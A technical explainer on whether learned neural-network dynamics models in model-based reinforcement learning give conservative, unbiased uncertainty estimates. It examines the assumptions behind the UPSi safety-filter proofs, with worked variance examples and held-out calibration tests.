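# When learned uncertainty estimates are consistent and unbiased, and what breaks these guarantees outside the training data

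## What a learned model reports about its own uncertainty

A learned dynamics model is a statistical model, now usually a neural network, that predicts how a system will respond to an action. Engineers fit it to recordings of a robot, a vehicle or a simulated machine and use its predictions to decide what the machine should do next. Many of these models output an error bar with every prediction. Proofs that a machine will stay inside safe limits, or will perform nearly as well as it could, often assume that these error bars are never too narrow, are centred on the right value, and tighten as data come in. Papers in the field state these assumptions in statistical terms, mainly "consistent" and "unbiased", but a trained network does not necessarily satisfy them.

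The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a program (the *agent*) learns by trial and error to collect reward. A *state* s is a list of numbers describing the system at one moment. For a cart balancing a pole, these are the position and speed of the cart and the angle and angular speed of the pole. An *action* a is the agent's input to the system, here a push on the cart. A *policy* is a rule for picking an action in each state. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a reset, and the *return* is the sum of rewards along a run, with later rewards discounted. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also fits a dynamics model to the transitions it has recorded and practises inside that model. Feeding each predicted state back in as the next input produces a simulated trajectory, called a *rollout*. Rollouts are useful because they take few resources and cannot damage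 the real system.

### The system and its noise

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the true system by one equation, where s′ is the next state:

s′ = μ(s,a) + L(s,a)W

The function μ gives the average next state. W is a random vector with mean zero, drawn afresh at every step. The matrix L scales W, so the noise can be stronger in some states than in others. The noise has covariance Σ(s,a) = L(s,a)L(s,a)ᵀ, whose diagonal holds the variance of each state variable. This *process noise* is part of the system, so collecting more data does not remove it.

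In the 2025 paper, W is a standard Gaussian. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper et al., 2026) keeps the equation but restricts W to a ball, ‖W‖² ≤ ε, and takes Σ to be diagonal. Its method, UPSi, is a safety filter. Before each step, UPSi searches for a sequence of actions that keeps every possible outcome within limits, and it changes the agent's action if necessary. Without the bound on W, the possible outcomes would cover the whole state space, because a Gaussian has no largest value.

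### How a network comes to output a variance

An ordinary network outputs one number per state variable. A probabilistic network outputs a mean and a variance, and the training loss has to teach it both. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, use the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian. For a single state variable, with predicted mean m and predicted variance v, each recorded transition contributes (up to constants)

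(m − s′)²/v + log v

Increasing the predicted variance v shrinks the squared-error term of the loss but raises the logarithmic term. If many transitions share roughly the same state and action, the loss is lowest when v equals their average squared error, as setting the derivative with respect to v to zero shows. The network can therefore learn how noisy the system is from its own residuals, without being given the noise level.

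A single network that predicts a mean and a variance cannot capture the uncertainty that comes from having little data, so Chua and colleagues train several such networks, called a *probabilistic ensemble*. Each network has its own dataset, made by drawing N transitions with replacement from the N on record, so some transitions are repeated and others are left out. Five networks were enough in all their experiments. The networks make similar predictions where the data are dense, but their predictions can differ elsewhere because there is little data to constrain them. To test this, Chua and colleagues fitted an ensemble to 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, sampled on two intervals with a gap between them. The predictions agreed near the data and tended to disagree far from it.

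A Bayesian model starts from a prior distribution over the functions that might describe the system. The data turn this into a posterior, which is narrow where the data determine the function well and wide where they do not. The posterior's width measures uncertainty, as disagreement between members does in an ensemble. Gaussian processes are the usual example in control. Chua and colleagues call Bayesian inference the principled way to represent this kind of uncertainty and treat the ensemble as a convenient approximation, in which picking a member at random is like sampling one plausible system from a posterior. The approximation is popular because Gaussian processes need much more computation as the dataset grows and fit abrupt dynamics poorly, such as a robot's foot striking the floor. Its drawback is that the prior is only implied by the starting weights and the training procedure, rather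 than written down where people can debate it.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose an ensemble of three members predicts the next value of one state variable. Their means are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and each gives a variance of 0.3. Picking a member at random and then sampling from its Gaussian gives a total variance with two parts:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

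The average variance is 0.30. The means have an average of 1.2 and deviate from it by −0.2, 0 and 0.2, so their variance is (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3 ≈ 0.027. The total is 0.30 + 0.027 = 0.327.

The 0.30 is the *aleatoric* part, the model's estimate of process noise. The 0.027 is the *epistemic* part, which reflects limited data or imperfect learning and should vanish as data accumulate. If the means move to 0, 1.2 and 2.4 and nothing else changes, the epistemic part rises to 0.96 and the total to 1.26, while the aleatoric part stays at 0.30. An agent that looked only at totals could not tell a noisy system from an unfamiliar one. Chua and colleagues point out that an exploring agent may keep choosing high-variance actions to learn from them, even when the variance is irreducible and there is nothing to learn.

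Rollouts also become less accurate when disagreement between ensemble members is treated as real noise. The common method does this by picking a member at random at each step. Frauenknecht and colleagues found in 2025 that, on a one-dimensional random walk, such rollouts soon spread much more widely than the true process. Their alternative, Infoprop, merges the members into one estimate before sampling. The merged variance is the harmonic mean of the members' variances (invert each, average, invert back), and the merged mean gives more weight to members with small variances. If three members all have a variance of 0.3, the merged variance and mean equal the ordinary averages. If their variances are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 and their means are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, the merged variance is 0.30 instead of 0.37, and the merged mean is about 1.13 instead of 1.2. A harmonic mean never exceeds the ordinary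 average, so this estimate has less margin for error if one member's variance is too small.

### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

When an agent uses a model to choose the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to choose one that the model overestimates, even if each estimate is unbiased. Suppose it compares 100 plans that are all worth 10, and the model's estimate of each has an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 12.5 on average, but the chosen plan will be worth 10.

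Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, call the problem *model exploitation* and write it as an inequality:

η(π) ≥ η̂(π) − C

Here η(π) is the return that policy π earns in the real system, η̂(π) is the return the model predicts for it, and C limits how far the real return can fall below the predicted one. C grows with the length of the rollouts and with the largest mismatch between the predicted and true distributions of next states anywhere in the region where the agent uses the model. An average mismatch would understate the risk, because optimisation can steer the agent to where the model's errors most inflate the predicted return.

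Short rollouts keep C small but make the agent short-sighted. The other remedy is to use the model only where it is accurate. Accuracy can't be observed without the true system, so the practical substitute is the *certain set*, the states and actions where estimated epistemic uncertainty is low enough. For UPSi, Frauenknecht and colleagues measure this by the ratio of aleatoric to total variance and require it to stay above a threshold. In the running example, the ratio is 0.30/0.327, or about 0.92. If the means are instead 0, 1.2 and 2.4, the ratio falls to 0.24, and any reasonable threshold would exclude that state and action.

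A safety filter needs this protection at least as much as an agent that maximizes reward. It searches for a sequence of actions that the model predicts to be harmless, and a sequence can pass that test either because it is harmless or because the model is wrong about it. However, the ratio contains only the model's own outputs, so membership in the certain set describes the ensemble, and inferring anything about the system from it requires further assumptions.

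### Two meanings of "consistent"

The *bias* of an estimate is its expected value minus the true value. A model is *calibrated* if its intervals contain the true value at the stated rate, so that 90% intervals contain it 90% of the time. A variance estimate is *conservative* if it is never below the true variance.

Even a modest overestimate of the noise variance makes a model conservative but miscalibrated. If the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.25, and the model predicts the right mean but a variance of 0.30, its 90% intervals will contain the outcome about 93% of the time. For safety, overestimating the variance is better than underestimating it.

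"Consistent" has two meanings. In statistics, a consistent estimate converges to the true value as data grow. In data fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, consistency guarantees that an estimate does not understate the actual error covariance, as Noack, Sijs and colleagues put it. Neither property implies the other. The ordinary sample variance converges to the true variance, but on any finite Gaussian sample it has roughly an even chance of falling below it. A procedure that always returned 100 for a variance of 0.25 would never understate the variance, but it would never converge to it either.

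The proofs discussed here use the data-fusion meaning of "consistent", which Frauenknecht and colleagues take explicitly from Julier and Uhlmann's *General Decentralized Data Fusion with Covariance Intersection*. A patent by the same two engineers, *Method and apparatus for fusing signals with partially known independent error components*, explains why the direction of the error matters: an understated covariance could lead the operator of a chemical plant to believe that a reaction is comfortably within safe bounds when the true state may well lie outside them.

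The patent also shows why it makes sense to treat an ensemble as a set of sensors. The Kalman update, the standard rule for combining estimates, gives a conservative result only if their errors are uncorrelated. Julier and Uhlmann describe a network in which people at one station see a faint hint of a tank battalion in a reconnaissance photograph and pass it on. When the hint comes back to them through the network, they mistake it for independent evidence and report the battalion with high confidence. Their remedy, covariance intersection, combines estimates without assuming that any of them is independent. Ensemble members are much like those stations because they all learn from resampled copies of the same recordings. Infoprop combines their estimates with a harmonic mean, which is covariance intersection with equal weights, because the correlations between members are unknown.

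In data fusion, the covariance has to cover an estimate's error from all sources. Frauenknecht and colleagues borrow a narrower version of this requirement, requiring only that the predicted variance cover the process noise. They therefore need a separate assumption about errors in the predicted mean.

### The three assumptions

After episode j, ensemble member e predicts the noise covariance Σₑʲ(s,a), and the certain set is Cʲ. For matrices A and B, A ⪰ B means that A gives at least as much variance as B in every direction of the state space. For UPSi, Frauenknecht and colleagues assume the following, where ŝ′ is the model's next state.

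- **Noise assumption:** Σₑʲ(s,a) − Σ(s,a) ⪰ 0, for every member e and all (s,a) in Cʲ.
- **Mean assumption:** E[ŝ′ | s,a] = E[s′ | s,a], for all (s,a) in Cʲ.
- **Improvement assumption:** Σₑʲ(s,a) ⪰ Σₑʲ⁺¹(s,a) ⪰ Σ(s,a), for every member e and all (s,a) in Cʲ; and Cʲ ⊆ Cʲ⁺¹.

The noise and mean assumptions first appeared in the 2025 paper on rollouts, in nearly the same form, as "consistent estimator" and "unbiased estimator". The UPSi proof uses them to enclose every state the system could reach, and uses the improvement assumption to show that old safe plans stay valid as training continues.

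All three claims apply to every point in a region, so a model that was right on average over the certain set could still violate them. This strictness is hard to avoid because a search can find and exploit isolated errors.

The UPSi paper's only support for the noise assumption is its claim that suitable initialisation of the variance can enforce it. Presumably each network starts with a variance well above any plausible noise, and training brings it down from there. But initialisation does not determine where the variance stops, because the loss pulls it towards the squared errors in the data and has no term that halts it at Σ. Away from the data, the loss does not constrain the variance directly. Chua and colleagues noticed that the variance output could take any value on unfamiliar states, and that in practice it occasionally collapsed to zero or exploded. They clamped it between the lowest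 and highest values found on the training data, which helped significantly. Such a clamp prevents a collapse to zero, but it cannot make the estimate conservative where the noise is greater than anything in the training data.

According to the UPSi paper, the mean assumption "typically holds" if the network has enough representational capacity. Capacity is necessary, because a network too small to express μ stays wrong however much data it gets, but a large network can also express many wrong functions. The expectation in this assumption is an average over members trained on a single dataset, not the usual statistical expectation over all the datasets one might have collected. In the running example, the assumption holds if the true mean is 1.2, even though two members are off by 0.2. If the true mean is 1.5, it fails by 0.3. The epistemic variance is 0.027 in both cases.

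The UPSi paper adds that the earlier work validated both assumptions. The evidence in that work comes mainly from the random walk, where the next state is the current state plus the action plus noise with a constant standard deviation of 0.01. Frauenknecht and colleagues ran the true process 1,000 times for 100 steps, trained five very small networks on the results and compared 1,000 simulated runs with the real ones. The Infoprop rollouts were slightly more random than the real runs and showed no substantial bias, as one would expect if both assumptions held. The researchers report similar behaviour on harder simulated robots. This is fair evidence that the assumptions can hold, but the random walk is close to the easiest possible case, because the system is linear, the noise is constant and the model is tested from the same start as its training data. The test also compares whole distributions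 of trajectories, while the assumptions are about each state and action.

The improvement assumption has the weakest support of the three. The UPSi paper says that it is common in episodic methods and cites an earlier control paper, but its use in other proofs is little evidence of how a neural network behaves when retrained on a larger dataset. In *All Models are Wrong*, Frauenknecht and colleagues, from the same group, write more cautiously that regions where the model is certain "typically grow" with more data. In their 2025 experiments on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the average length of Infoprop rollouts fell as training went on. Infoprop cuts a rollout off when estimated uncertainty gets too high, so a steadily growing certain set would suggest longer rollouts, although the policy and the cut-off thresholds were changing at the same time. Their explanation is that the model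 had overfitted its earliest data and then struggled to generalise.

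## When an estimate of process noise is consistent

The noise assumption requires a conservative estimate, meaning one that is not too low, but statistical theory mostly guarantees that estimates converge to the right value as data increases. The usual noise estimate generally converges, but it tends to be too low when data is limited. In a sufficiently flexible model, however, it does not converge to the right value.

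### How fitting a mean hides part of the noise

Take a linear regression with n measurements, p coefficients and Gaussian noise of variance σ². Least squares chooses the coefficients that bring the fitted values as close to the measurements as possible, so the fit follows some of the noise as well. The *residuals*, the gaps between measured and fitted values, therefore tend to be smaller than the noise. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared residual, and its expected value is

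σ²(n − p)/n

The noise in n measurements can vary in n independent directions, and fitting p coefficients absorbs the noise in p of them, so the variance estimate averages (n − p)/n times the true variance. With 50 measurements and 10 coefficients, the estimate is 20% too low on average and falls below the true variance in about 87% of datasets. If p stays at 10 while n grows, (n − p)/n approaches 1 and the estimate converges to the true variance. With 5,000 measurements, the estimate is only 0.2% too low on average, but it is still too low in about 54% of datasets.

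The convergence depends on p staying fixed. In 1948 Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott showed that a variance estimate can converge to the wrong value when the number of unknowns grows with the data. Suppose an engineer measures many objects twice each with the same instrument. Each object has its own unknown size, but the instrument's noise variance σ² is the same throughout. If one object gives readings of 9.8 and 10.4, the best estimate of its size is 10.1, and the average squared residual is 0.3² = 0.09. For any pair, this average is a quarter of the squared difference between the readings. The difference between two independent readings has variance 2σ², so the average squared residual has an expected value of σ²/2. Measuring more objects does not remove this bias, because each one adds another unknown size, and the estimate converges to half the true variance.

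A neural network flexible enough to fit every recorded transition underestimates the noise even more than Neyman and Scott's pairs do. The pairs correspond to p = n/2 in the formula above, while such a network corresponds to p = n, where the expected estimate is zero. In practice, the effective p is much smaller than the number of weights, because early stopping and penalties on large weights limit how closely the network fits the data. Engineers can't determine the effective p from the architecture, but they can compare the training residuals with those on held-out data. If the training residuals are much smaller, a variance fitted to them is too small for new data by roughly the same proportion.

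### Why removing the bias is not enough

Dividing the sum of squared residuals by n − p instead of n makes the estimate of σ² unbiased, but not conservative. An unbiased estimate averages σ² across datasets, so if it varies at all, it must sometimes be too low. In the regression with 50 measurements and 10 coefficients, it is too low about 53% of the time.

A conservative estimate therefore has to be too high on average, by a margin that someone has to choose. The number of *degrees of freedom* is n − p, here 40. With Gaussian noise, the sum of squared residuals divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with 40 degrees of freedom. It averages 40 and exceeds 26.5 in 95% of datasets, so multiplying the unbiased estimate by 40/26.5, about 1.51, gives a result that is at least σ² with 95% probability. No finite factor gives certainty, because 50 noisy measurements can by chance lie arbitrarily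 close to a straight line.

An estimate inflated to be probably conservative can still converge, because the inflation factor shrinks as data accumulate, from about 1.13 with 400 degrees of freedom to 1.04 with 4,000. Only conservatism requires deliberate inflation, and the likelihood loss that trains most probabilistic networks does not include any.

### What "at every state and action" adds

The calculation so far covers a single variance. Suppose an engineer divides the certain set into 100 cells, each with its own independent data and 40 degrees of freedom, and multiplies each variance estimate by 1.51. The chance that all 100 estimates are conservative is then 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. For that chance to be 95%, each estimate must have about a 99.95% chance of being conservative, which raises the factor to 2.37.

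| Degrees of freedom per estimate | Factor for one estimate | Factor for 100 estimates at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.54 | 7.91 |
| 40 | 1.51 | 2.37 |
| 400 | 1.13 | 1.28 |
| 4,000 | 1.04 | 1.08 |

The number of cells matters much less than the amount of data in each, but adding cells leaves less data per cell.

In UPSi, the noise assumption also applies to every state variable and every ensemble member. One test system is a simulated drone with 12 state variables, and the ensemble has five members, so each state and action involves 60 inequalities. All 60 must hold, though their failures are not independent because the members learn from much the same data.

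A continuous region contains infinitely many states, and no factor covers infinitely many unrelated estimates. To extend a claim from finitely many estimates to every point, a proof needs a limit on how fast the noise can change between them. Frauenknecht and colleagues assume such a limit for UPSi, namely that the noise scale L changes by at most a fixed constant times the distance between two points. They use that constant to bound other errors in the predicted region, but they do not derive the noise assumption from it. They also acknowledge that the constant is often unknown in practice.

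### How likelihood training makes the variance too small

The Gaussian likelihood loss from the previous section, (m − s′)²/v + log v, has no well-defined minimum if the network is flexible enough. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. ("Heteroskedastic" means that the noise level varies with the input.) If the predicted mean m passes exactly through a data point, the first term is zero there for any v, and the second falls without limit as v shrinks to zero. Penalising the weights of the mean network makes this less likely, but even a very smooth curve can hit a data point by chance. Wong-Toi and colleagues therefore argue that the variance needs its own penalty.

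They then mapped how the strengths of the two penalties affect the fitted model. If both are weak, the mean passes through the data and the predicted variances shrink to almost zero. If the penalty on the mean is strong and the one on the variance is weak, the mean stays smooth and the predicted standard deviation equals the absolute residual at each training point. These variances don't vanish, but they are too low at about 68% of the training points, because a Gaussian residual is smaller in magnitude than the noise's standard deviation about 68% of the time. If both penalties are very strong, the mean and variance are constant.

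Wong-Toi and colleagues conjecture that the best models lie in a region between these extremes, where both functions adapt to the data without overfitting. At weak penalties they found no such region, only a sharp boundary between the two kinds of overfitting. Their analysis reduces the search for good settings from two dimensions to one, and they report significantly better calibration on several datasets, including a large climate simulation. In their equations, the penalty's local strength is inversely proportional to the density of the data, so the variance function is flattest where data are sparse. A dynamics model fitted this way would tend to smooth away a narrow peak of noise there.

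Experiments with known noise confirm that the learned variance comes out too low. Detlefsen, Jørgensen and Hauberg (2019), in *Reliable training and estimation of variance networks*, fitted a mean network and a variance network to 500 points from the curve x·sin(x), with noise that grows with x. The mean was almost perfect, but the variance was significantly too low. They also used more than 130 years of daily maximum temperatures, treating each calendar day's variance across years as the true variance. A standard network with mean and variance outputs severely underestimated this variance. So did a Bayesian neural network and Monte Carlo dropout, which measures uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a network. An ensemble and a Gaussian process came much closer.

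The ensemble's good result doesn't show that the noise assumption holds. The assumption concerns each member's own variance, but an ensemble's total variance also includes the disagreement between members, so the standard network is the better guide. One overfitted member can also pull UPSi's noise estimate well below the true variance, because UPSi uses the harmonic mean of the members' variances. If the true variance is 0.25, four members predict 0.30 and one overfitted member predicts 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.25 but the harmonic mean is 0.15.

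### How the same loss makes the variance too large

Training with the likelihood loss can also overestimate the noise. The loss's gradient with respect to the predicted mean is proportional to (m − s′)/v, so transitions with a large predicted variance have little influence on the mean. This is useful when those transitions are noisy. But early in training, the network also predicts a large variance wherever its mean is still poor, which slows its learning of the mean there.

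Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* that a very simple problem can trigger this. They trained a network on the curve 0.4·sin(2πx) with noise of standard deviation 0.01. After 10 million updates the fit was still poor, while the same network trained on plain squared error found the best mean in 100,000. A flat line through this curve has an average squared error of about 0.08, 800 times the noise variance. Suppose the network has fitted one stretch well, with errors around 0.01, and another badly, with errors around 0.28, and that v matches the squared error in both. The slope is 0.01/0.0001 = 100 in the good stretch and 0.28/0.08 = 3.5 in the bad one, so the good stretch has almost 30 times the influence although it needs less correction.

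This failure is safe as far as the noise assumption is concerned, since the predicted variance is far above the noise. But it makes the mean prediction worse and the model less useful, because a safety filter will reject almost every plan that passes through a region where the predicted noise is enormous. Seitzer and colleagues also found that, in a task about predicting how an object moves, the transitions the network neglected, those with high predicted variance, were the most important ones because they captured non-trivial physical interactions.

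Their remedy multiplies each point's loss by v^β and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. With β = 0 the loss is unchanged, and with β = 1 the mean is trained as it would be with squared error. They recommend β = 0.5, which gives the two stretches in the example equal influence. This cut the typical prediction error from 0.0192 to 0.0064 on the object-moving task, and from 0.00163 to 0.00096 on a simulated robot arm.

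Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, went further and separated the two tasks completely. Their method trains the mean on plain squared error and prevents the variance output from altering any layers it shares with the mean. They prove that the mean is then exactly what a network with no variance output would learn. On a standard naval propulsion dataset, with outputs scaled to a variance of 1, standard likelihood training gave a held-out error of 0.533, compared with 0.0247 for both the new method and a mean-only network. The method matched the mean-only network on all 11 such datasets. Among methods whose means were no worse than the mean-only network's, its calibration was the best or tied for best on 8 of the 11.

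These results are good evidence about the mean and about average calibration, but not about conservatism. The calibration score compares how often outcomes fall in each part of the predicted distribution, averaged over the whole dataset, and penalises variances that are too large as well as too small. On Boston housing, a small dataset, the same method had an average held-out log-likelihood of −17.4, compared with −0.97 for the mean-only network with its variance fixed at 1. A value that low means some errors were many times larger than the predicted standard deviation. This may be a side effect of the improvement, because a mean that follows the training data more closely leaves smaller residuals, so fixing the upward error in the variance can expose the downward one.

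Detlefsen and colleagues addressed the downward error directly, with four changes:

- They built training batches from neighbouring points, so that each batch contained information about local noise, and reweighted the points to correct for the uneven sampling.
- They trained the mean and the variance in turn instead of together.
- They had the network predict a distribution over variances (an inverse-gamma distribution) instead of a single value.
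- They made the variance move to a preset value far from the data.

The combined method had the highest held-out log-likelihood on 10 of 13 datasets, and the neighbouring batches and the distribution over variances contributed most. The distribution is the most promising for safety proofs, because an engineer could use one of its upper quantiles as the noise estimate, much like the inflation factor above. Detlefsen and colleagues used the distribution to improve predictions but did not test whether such a quantile stays above the true variance.

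### When the data can reveal a varying noise level

If the noise may differ at every state and the agent has visited each state only once, no training method can determine the noise from the data. A reading of 10.4 is compatible with a mean of 10.4 and no noise, or with a mean of 9 and a noise standard deviation of 1.4. Detlefsen and colleagues make the same point about training batches. If a data point has no neighbours in its batch, all its information is used to estimate the mean and none is left to estimate the variance.

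Repeated measurements solve the problem, because taking the same action k times from the same state gives k − 1 degrees of freedom for estimating the noise there, whatever the mean is. This is easy in a simulator that can reset to a saved state, but a physical robot almost never returns to exactly the same state. Duplicate transitions in a dataset resampled to train an ensemble do not count as repeated measurements, because every copy contains the same noise sample.

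Process noise can also be estimated with the help of clean data. Stirn and colleagues added known noise to images of handwritten digits, then trained one model on the noisy images and another on the originals. Subtracting the second model's variance from the first's recovered the variance of the added noise. For gene-targeting experiments that biologists had repeated, Stirn and colleagues used averages of the repeats in place of clean data. Clean data and repeated experiments are available for few robots.

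In most dynamics problems, that leaves nearby states. If two transitions start from similar states and actions, half the squared difference between their outcomes is an estimate of the noise variance, with expected value

(σ₁² + σ₂²)/2 + (μ₁ − μ₂)²/2

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two true means and σ₁² and σ₂² the two noise variances. This is Neyman and Scott's pair again, with the correct divisor. The method never fits a mean, so no fit can absorb the noise. Any difference between the two means pushes the estimate up, which is the safe direction. The estimate is least accurate where the dynamics change abruptly, as when a robot's foot strikes the floor, but there too the error is upwards.

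A single pair gives a very noisy estimate, so *difference-based estimators* average over many neighbouring pairs. Wang, Brown, Cai and Levine analysed them in 2008 for the case of one input and evenly spaced measurements. Let α measure the smoothness of the mean, so that for α up to 1 the mean changes by at most a constant times distance to the power α, and let β measure the smoothness of the variance in the same way, with values above 1 for functions with smooth derivatives. In the worst case, the squared error of the best possible estimator shrinks at the slower of two rates:

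n^(−4α) and n^(−2β/(2β+1))

The first rate comes from the mean. Neighbouring measurements are 1/n apart, so their means differ by about n^(−α). That difference is squared in the variance estimate, and squared again when the estimate's error is squared. The second rate is the usual rate for learning a smooth function from noisy data. Once α exceeds 1/4, the second rate is always slower, so an unknown mean no longer affects how fast the noise level can be learned.

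Wang and colleagues also concluded that when the mean is rough, the residuals from the best estimate of the mean are often a poor basis for estimating the variance. That estimate is somewhat biased, because reducing the bias further would increase its random error, and the bias remains in the squared residuals. Probabilistic networks also estimate variance from residuals, usually those on their own training data.

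Averaging over neighbours also introduces a downward error. If the noise variance peaks at 0.5 in one state and falls to 0.1 nearby, an average over the neighbourhood might be 0.3. The estimate is then too low in the noisiest states, which matter most for safety. A smaller neighbourhood reduces this error but leaves fewer pairs to average.

High-dimensional systems make that choice much harder. With d inputs, the second rate becomes n^(−2β/(2β+d)). For a variance function with β = 2, halving the typical error takes about 6 times as much data with one input, 23 times as much for the cart and pole (four state variables and one action), and 1,000 times as much for the drone (12 state variables and four actions). These are worst cases over all functions of a given smoothness. Real machines usually have more structure, such as noise that depends on speed alone, and a network may learn it. But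 then the guarantee depends on that structure, which someone would have to know or check.

Neural networks can also estimate the two functions in separate stages. *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks* (2024) describes a method that fits the mean first, then fits a second network to the squared residuals. The paper compares this method with random forests and another standard regression method in five simulated scenarios, using the mean squared error of the estimated variance. This is a sensible measure of accuracy, but it penalizes underestimates and overestimates of the same size equally.

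Stirn and colleagues note that most Gaussian process models avoid the problem by assuming constant noise. If the true variance is 0.1 in half of the states and 0.4 in the rest, such a model's estimate will converge to about 0.25. The model will understate the noise in the noisier half however much data it gets.

### Can initialisation keep the variance high enough?

Frauenknecht and colleagues justify the noise assumption in UPSi by citing their 2025 rollout experiments, and add that the assumption "can be enforced via suitable variance initialization". In the following example, however, a high initial variance does not stop the prediction from falling below the true value. Suppose the true variance is 0.25, the average squared training residual is 0.20 because the mean has slightly overfitted, and the predicted variance v starts at 1. The average loss is 0.20/v + log v, and its slope is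 (v − 0.20)/v², which is positive for every v above 0.20. Small training steps therefore lower v to 0.20, and the starting value affects only how long this takes. The loss keeps improving after v passes the true value, from −0.586 at 0.25 to −0.609 at 0.20, so it gives no sign that v has become too small.

Stopping training when the loss on held-out data is lowest helps somewhat, because v should then end up close to the average squared error on that data, which overfitting does not shrink. But the held-out error is an estimate from limited data, so unless the engineer inflates v further, it can easily be too low by chance. Training also stops for all states at once, although v reaches the true variance sooner in some than in others. If v starts high, it might stay high in states with very few data, but the network shares its weights across states, so training on other states can lower v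 there too.

A hard floor on v would work better than a high starting value, because training cannot push v below it. A high starting value can delay an underestimate, but it cannot enforce the noise assumption in a network that trains to convergence. If the floor is at least as high as the greatest noise anywhere in the certain set, the noise assumption is guaranteed to hold. However, the engineer must know a bound on the noise before training, and the network adds nothing to the guarantee.

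The UPSi experiments do not fill this gap. Frauenknecht and colleagues trained an ensemble on 30,000 rollouts of a simulated cart and pole and found that its predicted regions contained the 100,000 simulated trajectories they checked. But those regions include extra margins for other errors, so they could contain the trajectories even if the estimated variance was slightly too low. The noise was also nearly constant. Its standard deviation was 0.003 plus 0.0005 times the pole's angle in radians, so it varied by only about 7% within the benchmark's limit of 24 degrees.

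### Checking the variance on held-out data

Engineers who build Kalman filters have a standard test for predicted covariances, and it carries over to learned models. For each held-out transition, compute the *normalised squared error*

q = (s′ − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s′ − m)

where S is the predicted covariance. With one state variable this is simply the squared error divided by the predicted variance. If the predictions are right and the noise is Gaussian, q averages d, the number of state variables. A higher average means that the errors are larger than the model predicts.

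For the cart and pole, d is 4. With 500 held-out transitions, the sum of the q values should follow a chi-squared distribution with 2,000 degrees of freedom, so an average above about 4.21 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If every predicted variance were 20% too low, the average would be about 5, and the test would almost certainly detect the error. Filter designers usually also reject averages that are too low, but the noise assumption allows them.

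The test of the noise assumption should use one member's own covariance for S, not the ensemble's total, because disagreement between members could hide a noise estimate that is too low. Errors in the predicted mean also increase q, so they can make an adequate variance fail the test but cannot make an inadequate one pass. Each member of a resampled ensemble already has some held-out data, because drawing N times with replacement from N transitions leaves out about 37% of them.

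Passing this test is weak evidence that the predicted variance is high enough, because the test detects only clear underestimates. Stronger evidence requires a test that assumes the variance is too low and looks for evidence against that assumption. With one state variable and 40 held-out transitions, the average of q must be below 26.5/40, or about 0.66, to conclude with 95% confidence that the predicted variance is at least the true one. The model therefore needs another inflation factor, since it has to predict roughly 1.5 times the actual noise variance to pass this stricter test with 40 transitions.

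An average over all states can also hide a region where the predicted variance is dangerously low. Suppose the predicted variance is twice the true one in 90% of states and a quarter of it in the remaining 10%. With one state variable, q then averages 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.85, and the model passes easily. An agent that searches for plans with little predicted noise will favor plans that go through the 10%. Underestimates tend to occur where the predicted variance is lowest, so testing those held-out transitions separately is an easy way to catch them.

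Testing every part of the certain set takes much more data. Splitting each of the drone's 16 inputs into two ranges gives 65,536 cells, and testing each cell with 40 held-out transitions would take about 2.6 million transitions. The drone experiment in the UPSi paper started with 65,536 transitions, an average of one per cell, and the model needed all of them for training.

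## When the bias of the mean prediction is negligible

The network learns its variance from its own residuals, so an error in the predicted mean makes the noise estimate larger. A model can therefore satisfy the noise assumption because its mean is wrong. The mean assumption is meant to rule this out by requiring the average prediction to be correct throughout the certain set.

This is a claim about *pointwise bias*, the expected prediction at one state and action minus the true mean there. Engineers usually report an average error over a test set instead. Signed errors can average to zero even when the model is wrong almost everywhere. Squared errors can't cancel, but their average can still be small if a large bias affects only a few states. That average also combines the bias with process noise and random variation in the fit.

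Whether a bias is negligible depends on the length of the rollout. Suppose errors add up from step to step, as in a random walk, and each step has a bias of 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. After one step, the bias is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. After 100 steps, both equal 1, because the bias adds up in full while the noise partly cancels.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

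Suppose the truth is y = x² plus noise with variance 0.01, x is spread evenly over [−1, 1], and each member of an ensemble fits a straight line to a resampled dataset. The best line has slope zero, by symmetry, and height 1/3, the average of x². As the amount of data grows, every member's prediction approaches 1/3 everywhere, so the disagreement between members goes to zero. At x = 1 the true mean is 1, so the bias there is −2/3, although the signed error averaged over the interval is zero.

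The misfit inflates the noise estimate. The average squared distance between x² and 1/3 is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, or about 0.089, so a model with a constant noise level estimates the variance at 0.099, about ten times the true value. This estimate satisfies the noise assumption by a wide margin. The model also passes the held-out test from the previous section, because the squared errors match the predicted variance on average. At x = 1, however, its 90% interval ends at about 0.85 and contains only about 7% of the outcomes.

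Averaging more members would not reduce the shared error of −2/3. If each of five members also had an independent error with standard deviation 0.05, averaging them would reduce the 0.05 to 0.022 and leave the −2/3 unchanged. Disagreement cannot reveal the shared error either, because it measures how far the members lie from their own average, and adding the same error to all of them leaves those distances unchanged. The next section sets out the conditions under which disagreement does track error.

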